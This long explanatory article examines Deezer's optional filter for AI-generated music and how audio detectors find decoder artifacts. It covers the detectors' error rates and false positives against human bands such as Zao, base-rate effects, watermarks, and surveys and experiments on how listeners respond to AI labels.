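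A filter that hid every song made with any AI would also hide many human performers. Lanternier says the switch is for people who want to "focus only on human creators and creations", and a singer who used a generated string section is still a human creator. Listeners who object to any use of AI will find the switch too weak, but a stricter one would hide human musicians because of the software they used.

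Two complaints on Deezer's forum show how hard it is to decide which songs count as AI-generated. In one, from August 2025, a user who writes lyrics and generates the music with AI objected that Deezer had flagged some of the songs as AI-generated. The tag was probably correct, since the user wrote only the lyrics.

The other complaint is stronger. A songwriter had written the words and melody of a song years earlier and paid singers to record it, but disliked the results. The songwriter then gave the music and a vocal recording to an AI generator, asked for a cover version, edited the output and added harmonies in their own voice. Deezer tagged the song as AI-generated. The added harmonies make the song only partly AI-generated, so if this account is accurate, the tool can flag songs that the policy isn't meant to cover.

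YouTube Music might leave this song unlabelled, because a person composed it, while Deezer hid it from anyone using the switch.

### Why Deezer doesn't delete everything

Lanternier's main argument for the switch is that listeners should have a choice. Lanternier says Deezer has seen "a clear user demand" for a filter and wants a future based on "transparency and choice". When Deezer announced the switch, it cited its 2025 survey with the polling company Ipsos, in which 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. The figure fell to 41% in the November 2026 survey. These results support offering a filter, but they don't show that most users want one imposed.

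Deezer does remove some AI tracks, however. In July it tightened its removal policy by deciding to take down tracks used for fraud instead of only discounting their fake plays, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. Because Deezer also deletes unplayed tracks, the AI tracks that remain should eventually be mostly ones that somebody has chosen to play.

If fraud is still as common as Deezer found in 2025, genuine plays of AI tracks make up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deleting the remaining tracks would make little difference to most listeners, but it would take away music that a few people like and punish uploaders who hadn't cheated.

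The switch doesn't change Deezer's royalty rules, which exclude fraudulent streams but not genuine plays of AI songs. The songwriter on the forum feared that the AI tag would mean losing royalties. Under the rules Deezer has described, the tag doesn't directly take away royalties, but it does make the song lose recommendations, and the switch will keep it out of some searches. Fewer people will then hear the song, which reduces its royalties.

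### Should Deezer hide AI music by default?

The best argument for leaving the switch off by default is that somebody who searches for "Enlly Blue" presumably wants to find Enlly Blue. If Deezer returned nothing, most people would think its search was broken, and they would have to find a setting they had never heard of to fix it.

False positives would also do more harm if Deezer hid AI-generated music by default. A human musician whom Deezer wrongly flags already loses recommendations and disappears from the searches of people who turn on the switch. Hiding by default would remove them from almost everyone's searches, even when fans search for them by name. Deezer would need a fast and reliable appeals process before it could reasonably do this.

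Most people rarely change their settings, so an optional switch will probably miss many of the listeners who would want it. Some are unlikely to look for it because they don't realize they hear AI music. In Deezer's November 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, which is hard to reconcile with what Deezer found in the libraries of its new subscribers.

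Deezer's appeal to choice is also not fully consistent, because listeners can decide whether to hear AI music only when they pick the songs themselves. The company already removes AI music from everyone's recommendations and hasn't announced a setting to bring it back. A listener who enjoys AI songs can search for them but can't ask Deezer to suggest more.

That is a reasonable place to draw the line. People who search for an artist have chosen what to hear, while people who open a mix have left the choice to Deezer, and most of them probably expect music by people. Searches for a mood or a genre, such as "sleep piano" or "sad country songs", are harder to classify. They are closer to asking for a recommendation, because the listener has no particular artist in mind and will probably play something near the top of the list.

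Deezer could hide AI tracks from those searches by default and still show them when somebody enters an exact artist name or song title. It could also ask all users once whether they want AI music in their results. This would reach people who never open the settings menu, and Deezer wouldn't have to guess what they want. An optional switch for every kind of search is simpler to build and explain, but it does less to protect the listeners who know least about the problem.

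### Deezer sells the tool behind the switch

Deezer has a commercial interest in detecting AI-generated music because it offers to license its detection tool to streaming services, distributors and organisations that collect royalties. Billboard uses the tool to determine which songs on its charts are AI-generated. Deezer applied for two patents on its detection methods in December 2024, and the European and American patent offices published the applications in June 2026.

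The switch is a good advertisement for Deezer's detection tool because it shows potential customers that the company trusts the tool enough to filter search results with it. Wendel's announcement also promotes the licensing business and includes a link for companies that want to buy.

It may also bring in subscribers. In July 2025 one forum user wrote that they joined Deezer because of its AI labels. A year later Deezer released a scanner that lets people check their playlists for AI songs, including those on rival services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry*. Someone who finds AI songs in a Spotify playlist has a new reason to consider Deezer, and Deezer's July 2026 press release ends with instructions for moving a music library to its service.

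None of this makes the switch a bad idea. A company that sells detection also has a strong reason to avoid mistakes, because musicians it wrongly hid would complain in public and customers would notice. But selling detection could also make Deezer slow to admit how many human-made songs the switch hides or how many AI songs it misses. Deezer could address this by publishing how many labels it removes after complaints and letting outside researchers test the filter once it is live.

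## How software detects AI-generated music, and how often it errs

Deezer's filter and YouTube Music's label both rely on detection tools. The best published detectors classify more than 99% of tracks correctly when the music resembles their training examples. They often do worse on songs from new generators, and some do much worse on human recordings from an unfamiliar source. Deezer's researchers have published the basic method behind their tool, so outsiders have tested it.

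### From a recording to a score

A detector usually starts by turning the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. Time runs from left to right, frequency rises from bottom to top, and brighter spots mark louder sound. A long flute note appears as a stack of horizontal lines, and a drum hit appears as a vertical stripe.

The spectrogram then goes to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on thousands of examples known to be human-made or AI-generated. The classifier gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal settings to bring the scores closer to the right answers. After enough examples, it can score songs that weren't in the training set.

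Someone has to choose the threshold score above which the tool flags a track as AI-generated. At a threshold of 0.9, it flags a track that scores 0.93 but not one that scores 0.85. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human musicians' tracks that are wrongly flagged but lets more generated songs through.

Poorly chosen training examples can make a detector seem more accurate than it is. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), the first paper on the subject from Deezer's team, gave the example of a training set in which the human-made music was mostly classical and the generated music was mostly rap and pop. A classifier could score well on it just by recognising classical music. File formats could cause the same problem, because the generator Riffusion exported all its songs as MP3s of the same quality.

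The team avoided this by making generated copies of human songs. Many music generators first produce a musical sequence in a compressed code, then use a decoder to turn that code into sound. The researchers took 25,000 recordings in 16 genres from the Free Music Archive, an open collection, compressed each one and ran it back through nine decoder setups, which produced 225,000 copies. Each copy had the same notes, performance and file quality as the original, so only the decoder's traces could distinguish the two.

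The best classifier correctly identified 99.8% of the test examples from snippets of less than a second. It also correctly identified 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that MusicGen, a generator from Meta, had made from text prompts. The training set had contained no songs composed by a model, so the decoder's traces were apparently enough to identify them. But MusicGen's decoder, Encodec, was one of those used in the training set, so the test didn't show that the classifier could handle an unfamiliar decoder.

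### Why generators leave regular traces

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by the same three researchers and their colleague Kamil Akesbi, explains where the traces come from. A decoder has to turn perhaps a few hundred values per second into the tens of thousands that a digital recording needs. It often does this in several steps called deconvolutions, each of which multiplies the number of values.

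A deconvolution with a stride of *k* places *k* − 1 zeros between neighbouring values and then smooths the result with a short filter. Inserting the zeros fills the wider frequency range with copies of the original spectrum. Signals inside a decoder tend to have a strong peak at 0 Hz, which represents their average level, and each copy includes that peak. If the original signal has *f* values per second, the new peaks sit at *f*, 2*f*, 3*f* and so on, up to half the new sampling rate.

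For example, a step with a stride of 8 that receives 1,000 values per second puts out 8,000, which can represent frequencies up to 4,000 Hz. The peaks fall at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. The smoothing filter has only a few adjustable numbers, so it is unlikely to remove every peak.

Each later step copies the earlier peaks and adds its own. Encodec has four steps with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320 and create 161 peaks. In the version that produces 48,000 values per second, the peaks are 150 Hz apart.

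A violin also produces evenly spaced peaks, but they move whenever the player changes note, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies. Deezer's researchers therefore average the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the melody but keeps the fixed peaks. They then subtract the smooth background, keep the range from about 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, where melody interferes less, and call the result a fingerprint.

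The theory predicts that the peaks' positions depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. To check this, the team trained one decoder, DAC, four times. Two versions learned from the same music with different random starting values, and the other two learned from different collections. All four had peaks in the same places, although the heights varied slightly.

So a company can't remove these traces just by training its generator on more or better music. But if it redesigns the decoder, for example to improve the sound, it may defeat a detector by accident.

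### A test on Suno and Udio

The researchers then trained a very simple classifier on the fingerprints. It had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 20 million in SpecTTTra, a rival detector. The generated songs came from SONICS, a public dataset of Suno and Udio tracks, and the human ones came from the Free Music Archive. The two Udio versions are named after the length, in seconds, of the songs they make.

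| Source of the music | Generator version in training? | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | – | 99.97% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.9% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.8% |

The classifier did very well on older versions of Suno that it hadn't trained on, but it missed most of the Udio 32 songs. The researchers suspect that Udio changed its decoder between the two versions. SpecTTTra caught 96% of the Udio 32 songs in its creators' test, which used different human recordings. This suggests that generated music probably contains other traces that detectors can use.

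Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-Music Detection*, the page that hosts the paper's code, that the published method is one component of Deezer's more elaborate production tool, and they warn that the two can give significantly different results. Researchers can use the code freely, but companies need Deezer's permission because Deezer has filed two patent applications.

Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, said in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that the team began with complicated AI methods in 2022. The team later found that fairly simple signal processing was enough to detect music from most generators. Deezer had a first version running in September 2023, more than a year before it announced the tool.

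### New generators

Deezer's first paper had already found the weakness seen in the Udio 32 result. A classifier trained on one family of decoders usually caught almost none of the tracks generated with another. It seemed to treat any recording that lacked familiar traces as human-made. That default is good for human musicians, but music from a new generator can go undetected until somebody updates the tool.

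Detectors can still do badly on songs from generators newer than their training examples. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), a project by engineering students in Lyon and two Deezer researchers, tested SpecTTTra on one such generator, Suno v5. The team measured its F1 score, which combines the share of generated songs a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct; a perfect score is 1. SpecTTTra scored 0.965 on Suno v3.5 and only 0.36 on Suno v5. The team's own detector, which had trained on Suno v5, scored 0.998, but they say their detector wouldn't generalise to other generators either.

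Retraining is quick, at least for small detectors like this one, which took under five minutes on a consumer graphics card. Noticing a new generator and getting enough songs from it is harder. Anyone can make examples with Suno and Udio, but a fraudster with a private generator, such as the one Michael Smith's business partner supplied songs from, wouldn't provide any.

Wendel says that Deezer can extend detection to almost any similar generator if it has example songs, and that it has made "significant progress" on detecting generated music without such examples, though the announcement gives no figures for that progress. In *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, Lee (2026) names two well-known AI acts that lacked labels on Deezer and four other services.

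Results were more encouraging in *MUSEBENCH*, a large benchmark from October 2026. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) collected 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators, and tested 11 detectors. In one experiment, they left each generator out of training in turn, then tested the detectors on its music. Several neural networks that work from spectrograms often stayed above 95% accuracy, while Deezer's published method was unstable and missed many tracks from some generators.

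The researchers suggest that the neural networks did well partly because some of the generators were trained on the same music. Shared decoders may be a better explanation, since training data had little effect on the peaks in Deezer's experiment. Two of the ten generators, MusicGen and MAGNeT, use Encodec, so leaving out MusicGen while keeping MAGNeT doesn't test a detector on an unfamiliar decoder.

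### Unfamiliar human music

The benchmark's most worrying result for musicians is that detectors flagged human recordings as AI-generated. Liu and colleagues tested the detectors on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. Modern music generators didn't exist then, so every flag was a false positive.

Deezer's published method did best, classifying 94.4% of them correctly. The next two detectors reached 79.8% and 75.8%, and the rest fell below 60%. Several of these had scored above 99% on the benchmark's main test. They had probably learned features of the particular human recordings in that test, such as how their source had encoded them. Deezer's team had tried to avoid this problem by making copies.

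Even in the best result, Deezer's method wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human tracks, or nearly 500 songs, compared with 0.03% in Deezer's own test. That test was easier because its human music came from the same archive as the training examples. Liu and colleagues also used excerpts of only ten seconds, and found in other experiments that longer ones improve accuracy. Neither figure is the error rate of Deezer's production tool, but the gap shows that a detector's accuracy on music from one source is a poor guide to its accuracy on music from another.

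The benchmark also included two commercial products. Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human tracks in its sample and did about as well overall as random guessing. Ircam Amplify's flags were correct 98.6% of the time, but it missed 28.9% of the generated tracks.

### Ordinary processing

Before a song reaches a streaming service, somebody has usually adjusted the balance of bass and treble (equalisation), evened out the loudness and compressed the file. In *MUSEBENCH*, Deezer's published method still caught most generated tracks after changes like these. It missed 5.2% after loudness adjustment, 6.4% after equalisation, 7.7% after compression to AAC and 12.3% after compression to MP3. Ircam Amplify missed 63.6% of the MP3s.

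Processing might also make human recordings look generated, which would be worse for musicians. Afchar and colleagues found no sign of this in their first detector, which still recognised at least 99% of human tracks after every change they tried. But *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) compared generated songs with edited versions of human songs from YouTube and found that the edited audio was a significant challenge. Editing can leave its own artifacts in the frequency spectrum, which a detector trained only on clean originals may misclassify as traces of a generator.

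Altered audio can also escape detection, although Dugelay and colleagues designed their detector to withstand one common kind of alteration.

### Why partly AI-generated tracks are harder

A high score means that the traces of AI generation are strong, which could be because of one prominent generated part. The score doesn't measure how much of a song a model made, and Afchar and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.6 as "60% AI".

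Moussallam acknowledged in the interview with TechRadar that Deezer flags an album when the markers are strong enough for the company to be confident that AI generated it "at some point". The tool can't tell whether a song also contains a few human elements, so Deezer can't really say that it detects only fully AI-generated songs. This fits the complaint from the songwriter on Deezer's forum, whose own harmonies didn't prevent an AI tag. Deezer's counts of "fully" AI-generated tracks therefore probably include some partly AI-generated ones.

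Deezer is now working on detecting AI in individual stems, the separate recordings of each instrument or voice in a song. This would help only if generated stems contain clear traces of AI. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) compared real and AI versions of individual stems at frequencies up to 5,000 Hz. The guitars differed clearly, the vocals only very slightly and the basses hardly at all. This suggests that a song with a generated bass line could pass as human more easily than one with a generated guitar part. Deezer's published method mainly uses higher frequencies, where the differences could be larger.

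Liu and colleagues tried to test detectors directly on music made partly by humans and partly by AI. They asked 31 professional musicians how to improve a set of human compositions, turned the comments into prompts, and had an AI generator remix those tracks and similar ones. Deezer's published method missed 36.8% of the remixes and Ircam Amplify missed 39.6%, while the best neural network detected all of them.

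That perfect score looks less impressive because the generator produced all the audio in the final versions of the tracks, even though people had written the original music. A song with a real singer over a generated backing is a different problem, because part of its sound never went through a decoder.

Training a detector for such songs also requires a correct answer for every example, so people would first have to decide how much AI use makes a song count as AI-generated.

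### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Some of this guesswork would be unnecessary if generators marked their output. A watermark is an inaudible signal in the audio that matching software can find. Provenance metadata, such as the Content Credentials that YouTube reads on videos, accompanies the file but isn't part of the sound.

Either mark would be much stronger evidence than a detector's score. A human recording would not normally contain Suno's watermark, so false positives should be rare. A watermark could also identify the generator, which a service would need to know if a court ordered it to remove one company's songs. Moussallam gave the possibility of such an order as one reason Deezer built its detector.

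Watermarks and metadata work only if the company behind the generator adds them, and for watermarks it must also share a way to read them. Editing software or a distributor can then remove the metadata. A missing mark is almost no evidence that people made a song, because the generator may not add marks or the mark may have been lost.

Afchar and colleagues thought watermarks could stop most ordinary users from spreading unlicensed generated music, but called the technique "far from flawless". That seems right, since watermarks would work well for a hobbyist who uploads a Suno song and forgets to declare it, but would do little to stop a fraudster with a private generator, who has good reason to leave them out.

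The methods work best together. SoullessMusic, an independent website that tracks AI music on Spotify, runs open-source detectors and also checks each track's metadata for tags from known generators, according to 404 Media. Its creator then reviews users' submissions by hand before adding them to the database. This is probably close to the best approach for a small site, but manual review would not be feasible for 90,000 tracks a day.

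### How a 99% accurate tool can be wrong half the time

As an illustration, suppose a detector catches 99% of AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It checks 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are AI-generated.

A detector that correctly classifies 99% of AI tracks and 99% of human tracks can still be wrong in half of its flags. If 100 of 10,000 tracks are AI-generated, it catches 99 of them, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 human tracks, which is another 99.

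Now suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 tracks are AI-generated. The same detector catches 4,950 of them and wrongly flags 50 human tracks, so 99% of its flags are correct. The detector's error rates are the same, but it has more AI tracks to find and fewer human tracks to flag by mistake.

| AI tracks among 10,000 | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
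|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | about 1 | 99% |

The share of flags that are correct is *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*), where *a* is the share of tracks that are AI-generated, *c* is the share of those that the tool catches, and *w* is the share of human tracks it wrongly flags. When AI tracks are rare, *w* affects the result far more than *c* does. In the last row, for example, cutting false positives to one in 10,000 human tracks makes the tool's flags reliable even in a catalogue with very little AI music.

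The second row roughly describes Deezer's new deliveries, about half of which are AI-generated. A distributor whose customers submit mostly human-made music is closer to the first row. For albums released before music generators existed, every flag is wrong, however accurate the tool is.

A real product shows the same effect. Ircam Amplify's detector was correct in 98.6% of its flags, but more than two-thirds of the tracks in the sample were AI-generated. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the human tracks. If those rates held in a catalogue with 1% AI music, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

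Each human track has a 1% chance of being flagged in both of the first two rows, so the higher proportion of correct flags in the second row doesn't reduce an individual musician's risk of being wrongly flagged. That risk is the false positive rate, while a service can use the proportion of correct flags to judge how far to trust a flag.

Tagging an album only when it has at least two flagged songs would lower the risk of wrongly tagging a human album. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, about 11% of human albums with 12 tracks would have at least one wrong flag, but only about 0.6% would have two or more. The errors wouldn't be independent, though, because songs on one album tend to share instruments, effects and a sound engineer. A band with an unusual sound could have all 12 songs wrongly flagged.

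In June Deezer (2026) said that it detects fully AI-generated music with 99.8% accuracy. This could mean that it catches 99.8% of AI tracks, in which case the figure doesn't measure false positives. Deezer also claims that it mistags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks, which is more useful. It receives about 90,000 tracks a day besides the AI-generated ones, so at that rate it would make up to nine mistakes a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. If it instead mistagged 0.2% of human-made tracks, it would make about 180 mistakes a day.

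### Musicians wrongly flagged

The distributor TuneCore made the best-documented mistake, before the music reached any streaming service. In April 2026 it flagged new music by Zao, an American metalcore band, for using generative AI. The band had used TuneCore for more than a decade and, according to VICE, couldn't get a person there to explain the accusation.

Zao responded by publishing its recording session. Heaven's Metal Magazine's *ZAO Flagged for Generative AI* (2026) describes drifting timing, audible breaths, separately recorded drums and cymbals, and a warning that one track was too loud. "If we were using AI it did its job poorly," the band wrote in a statement quoted in Metal Anarchy's *Zao* (2026).

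TuneCore reversed the flag after the band complained, and Zao announced a digital release of the four-song record, *Pillars*, for 26 June. It isn't clear whether TuneCore changed its decision because of the session files or the bad publicity. The cause of the flag is also unknown. Zao had run everything except the drums and vocals through a digital guitar processor, which may have left traces that triggered the flag, but this is a guess.

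TuneCore's parent company, Believe, had tightened its rules that same month. According to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), a Chinese article on musicians falsely suspected of using AI, Believe said it would use detection to block music made with unlicensed generators, and even partial use of AI could make a song ineligible. Enforcing a rule that covers partial use requires a more sensitive detector than enforcing Deezer's policy, and more sensitive detectors usually produce more false positives.

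Other musicians have made similar complaints:

- Papa Michigan, a veteran Jamaican dancehall artist, objected after TuneCore flagged one of his songs. He posted footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on it, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026).
- JKLN, an independent artist, said that she wrote, produced, recorded and mixed "I Need U" herself. Her distributor, Ditto Music, flagged it as AI-generated and pulled it from Apple Music, iTunes and TikTok, while Spotify kept it, as Wieduwilt, in *Real artist’s song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music*, reported.

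In all three cases a distributor made the accusation. A false accusation by a distributor is worse for a musician than a mistaken label on one service, because a distributor can block a song from many services at once. The musician also may not be able to see which tool the distributor used or what score the song received.

Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that electronic music receives the most false positives, including synthesizer tracks from the 1980s. This is probably because synthesizers and drum machines can repeat exactly the same frequencies throughout a song, so averaging over time wouldn't blur them as it blurs a singer's melody.

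Boisvert concludes that detectors often do more harm than good. The harm to the musicians is real, but the article gives no error rates for the four tools it names and doesn't compare their mistakes with the number of generated songs they catch. Without detectors, people would still falsely accuse musicians of using AI. When Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years' experience, asked 210 strangers about his remake of a song he had released in 2010, about 10% of the responses mentioned AI, 凤凰网 reported. Some listeners doubted that he had made it himself.

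Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false positive can cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They say that a detector's score shouldn't be the only basis for automatic enforcement and that a person should be involved in the decision. Two of them work for Deezer, which nevertheless automatically removes tracks it detects as AI-generated from its recommendations.

Deezer could at least have staff review complaints. If its stated error rate is right, it would get fewer than ten genuine complaints a day about new music. But people who upload generated songs could complain too, so Deezer would need to ask for evidence. Session files like Zao's would help, although a musician who recorded a song on a phone in one take may not have any.

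## What listeners say they want, and what a label changes

Deezer says its users want to filter out AI-generated music, and YouTube says listeners want transparency. In surveys, most people want to know whether a song is AI-generated, and fewer want a filter. It is harder to find out what they would play. Someone may want to know that a song is AI-generated and still play it, or ask for a filter and never switch it on. Experiments on AI labels have produced mixed results.

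### Deezer's survey

Deezer's figures come from a survey it paid Ipsos to run in October 2025. Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Deezer published the results that November. Some of the results cover only the 6,791 respondents who used music streaming.

| Answer about fully AI-generated music | Share | Who answered | What it measures |
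|---|---|---|---|
| It should carry a clear label | 80% | Everyone | Wanting information |
| I'd like to know if a service recommends it | 73% | Streaming users | Wanting information |
| I'd like to filter it out | 45% | Streaming users | Wanting a filter |
| I'd skip it without listening | 40% | Streaming users | Expected listening |
| I'd listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | Streaming users | Expected listening |

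The gap between the second and third rows matters most for the two October measures because it shows that at least 28% of streaming users wanted to know about AI recommendations but didn't ask for a filter. A good label might be enough for them. Deezer's phrase "a clear user demand" slightly overstates support for a filter, since fewer than half of streaming users asked for one.

The last two rows add up to 106%, so at least 6% of streaming users said both that they would skip AI music without listening to it and that they would try it once. They may have meant that they'd try one song and skip the rest, or many people may never have thought about the question before Ipsos asked it.

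Deezer's release paraphrases the questions and mostly gives only the share who agreed. The 20% who didn't say they wanted labels could be opponents, people with no opinion or a mixture. Even if all of them opposed labels, supporters would outnumber them four to one. The 55% who didn't ask for a filter are harder to interpret, since few people have a reason to object to a filter they can leave off.

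The question about music charts is the only one with figures for both sides. Of all respondents, 52% wanted to keep fully AI-generated songs out of the main charts and 11% wanted to treat them the same as human-made ones. The remaining 37% presumably preferred something in between or had no view.

The 80% figure is probably a little high, because people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, and listeners give up nothing by having labels. A survey would reveal more if it asked whether they would pay slightly more for a service that labels AI music, or accept some wrong labels on human musicians' songs.

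### Demand outside Deezer's survey

A survey by the entertainment data company Luminate, reported by Michigan Public, found that people were more likely to feel uncomfortable than comfortable with AI in music. About a third were indifferent. Interest fell between May and November 2025 as some people switched from a positive to a negative view. The results include partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics, and respondents viewed music made entirely by AI more negatively. Deezer had no part in the survey, so it is useful independent evidence of listeners' attitudes, but it didn't measure whether they want a label or a filter.

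Opinion may have been milder when AI music was mostly hypothetical. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found no clear rejection of AI music among 2,000 German-speaking respondents. Their article *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) says they surveyed these people in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone could generate a pop song by typing a sentence. The questions and countries differ from Luminate's, so comparing the results can't show how far opinion has moved.

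Some listeners strongly want a filter. On Spotify's community forum, the user who started the long thread *Mark / Disable AI Generated Songs* asked for a label and a way to remove the songs entirely. Digimuziek's *Deezer doet het* (2026), a post on a Dutch site about streaming, reports that 15,000 Spotify users support the request. That is a lot of people for a forum thread, but a tiny fraction of Spotify's audience. Listeners who don't care about the issue have little reason to post, so the thread doesn't measure how common the wish is.

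One commenter had cancelled Spotify after roughly ten years, giving AI music as the reason, and moved to Deezer. In a later thread, *Setting to turn off AI generated material*, a user described adding some songs they liked by an act called Noah Nine to a playlist, then removing them all after finding out that the singer wasn't human. The user said a label would be "NOT SATISFACTORY" because they never wanted to hear such songs in the first place.

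### How 97% of people failed the blind test

Ipsos also played everyone in Deezer's survey three songs, and Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. The clips were all rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two came from AI software and the third from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

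*97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, O'Brien's article for The Verge, explains that Ipsos asked participants which of three songs, "if any", were completely AI-generated. Anyone who misjudged even one song counted as a failure, so someone who got two right was grouped with someone who got none right.

So the 97% failure rate sounds worse than it is, but the 3% pass rate is also surprisingly low, because people who couldn't hear any difference should have passed more often by guessing at random.

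| How people answer | Chance of getting all three right | Expected passes among 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin for each song | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 1,125 |
| They know exactly one song is human and pick it at random | 1 in 3 (33.3%) | 3,000 |
| They guess, but call each song AI only one time in five | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 (3.2%) | 288 |
| Actual result | 3% | about 270 |

The words "if any" mean that listeners didn't know how many songs were AI-generated, so one in eight is the fairer comparison. The Independent reported instead that 97% had failed to pick out the human song, but if that had been the task, guessing would have produced 3,000 correct answers.

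The third row shows one possible explanation for the low score. If a listener calls each song AI with probability *p*, regardless of how it sounds, the chance of passing is *p*²(1 − *p*), or about 3% when *p* is a fifth. Most people in 2025 probably assumed that a human had made a song unless something sounded wrong, and anyone who does so will usually fail a test in which two of the three songs are AI-generated.

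Misleading songs are another explanation, because one such song can push thousands of people toward the same wrong answer. O'Brien played the same clips to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual answers were correct, which is close to chance for so few answers. Several of the ten thought one song was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they answered that it was real.

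*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a similar result. Without labels, only 13.7% of listeners correctly identified the origins of the calm music, compared with 56.9% for the upbeat music. The same people can score poorly or fairly well depending on which songs the researchers choose, and Deezer's test used only three.

Larger selections of songs give less dramatic results. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, each with one human recording and one track that a Suno user had shared online. When listeners named one song as the AI track, they were right 53% of the time for randomly paired songs, which is no better than chance. That rose to 66% for similar songs and 75% for similar songs with lyrics. Comparing similar songs apparently makes the differences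 easier to hear.

Those percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was or that they didn't know. Only about a third of all answers were right. People who knew about AI music or had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, and listeners mentioned voices most often as a clue. The AI songs dated from February 2025 or earlier, so current ones are probably harder to spot.

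Musical training didn't help much in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026). In the test, 71 trained listeners heard 18 short melodies by humans, AI or both, and their guesses about who made each one were only very weakly related to the truth. The melodies had no singing, so listeners couldn't use the most popular clue.

These tests measure whether people can hear the difference, not whether they care about it. They still strengthen the case for labels, because listeners who want to avoid AI music, or are just curious whether they're hearing it, can't tell by ear.

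### The same song with a different credit

Researchers can test what a label changes by playing people the same recording and varying only what those people are told about who made it. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 studies of listeners, including several such experiments. Crediting AI often lowered ratings, but some experiments found no effect, and one found that listeners felt slightly more positive about songs with an AI label.

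Friedrichsen and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how labeling AI songs changes what listeners would pay for them. In 2024 they tested 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Some heard human songs and others AI songs, with or without being told which. Those who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay as much for them as for the human songs. When told that the songs were AI-generated, listeners appreciated them less, were less likely to listen again and would pay less. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop. In an earlier experiment with 425 people and only dance music, disclosure made no difference.

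Genre could explain some of the disagreement between studies. He and Sun describe five experiments by Shank and colleagues in which crediting music to an AI lowered ratings of classical music but had little or no effect on ratings of some electronic music. Listeners already expect machines in electronic music, so the label may not bother them. In an experiment by Ansani and colleagues, 120 people liked the same classical piano recordings less when they thought an AI was playing.

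But Chia and colleagues found no general dislike of the AI label in pop. They labelled the same eight AI-generated pop songs as human or AI for 64 listeners, who were equally willing to hear or buy the songs under either label. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* notes that the listeners were students in Singapore, so other groups might react differently. With 64 people, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect.

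Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, divided 178 people into three groups and had them rate instrumental tracks from the generators Suno and Stable Audio on a scale from 1 to 5. The group told that AI had composed the music gave an average rating of 2.88, and the group told that it came from film soundtracks gave 3.18. The third group, which was told to expect a mixture of human and AI pieces and had to guess which was which, gave 2.87.

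The researchers never told the "soundtrack" group that a human had written the music, so its higher rating may not reflect a penalty for AI. Perhaps the mention of films made the music sound better. The third group's low rating suggests that suspicion of AI may lower a song's rating as much as a label does. If so, listeners who know that a service is full of unlabelled AI music may enjoy everything on it slightly less, and reliable labels would help human musicians. But the third group was trying to detect AI, which most people don't do in everyday listening.

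When Stammer and colleagues adjusted for listeners' attitudes to AI and other personal differences, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes explain most of the gap. But the plausible range for the adjusted gap runs from just below zero to 0.43 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with the original 0.30.

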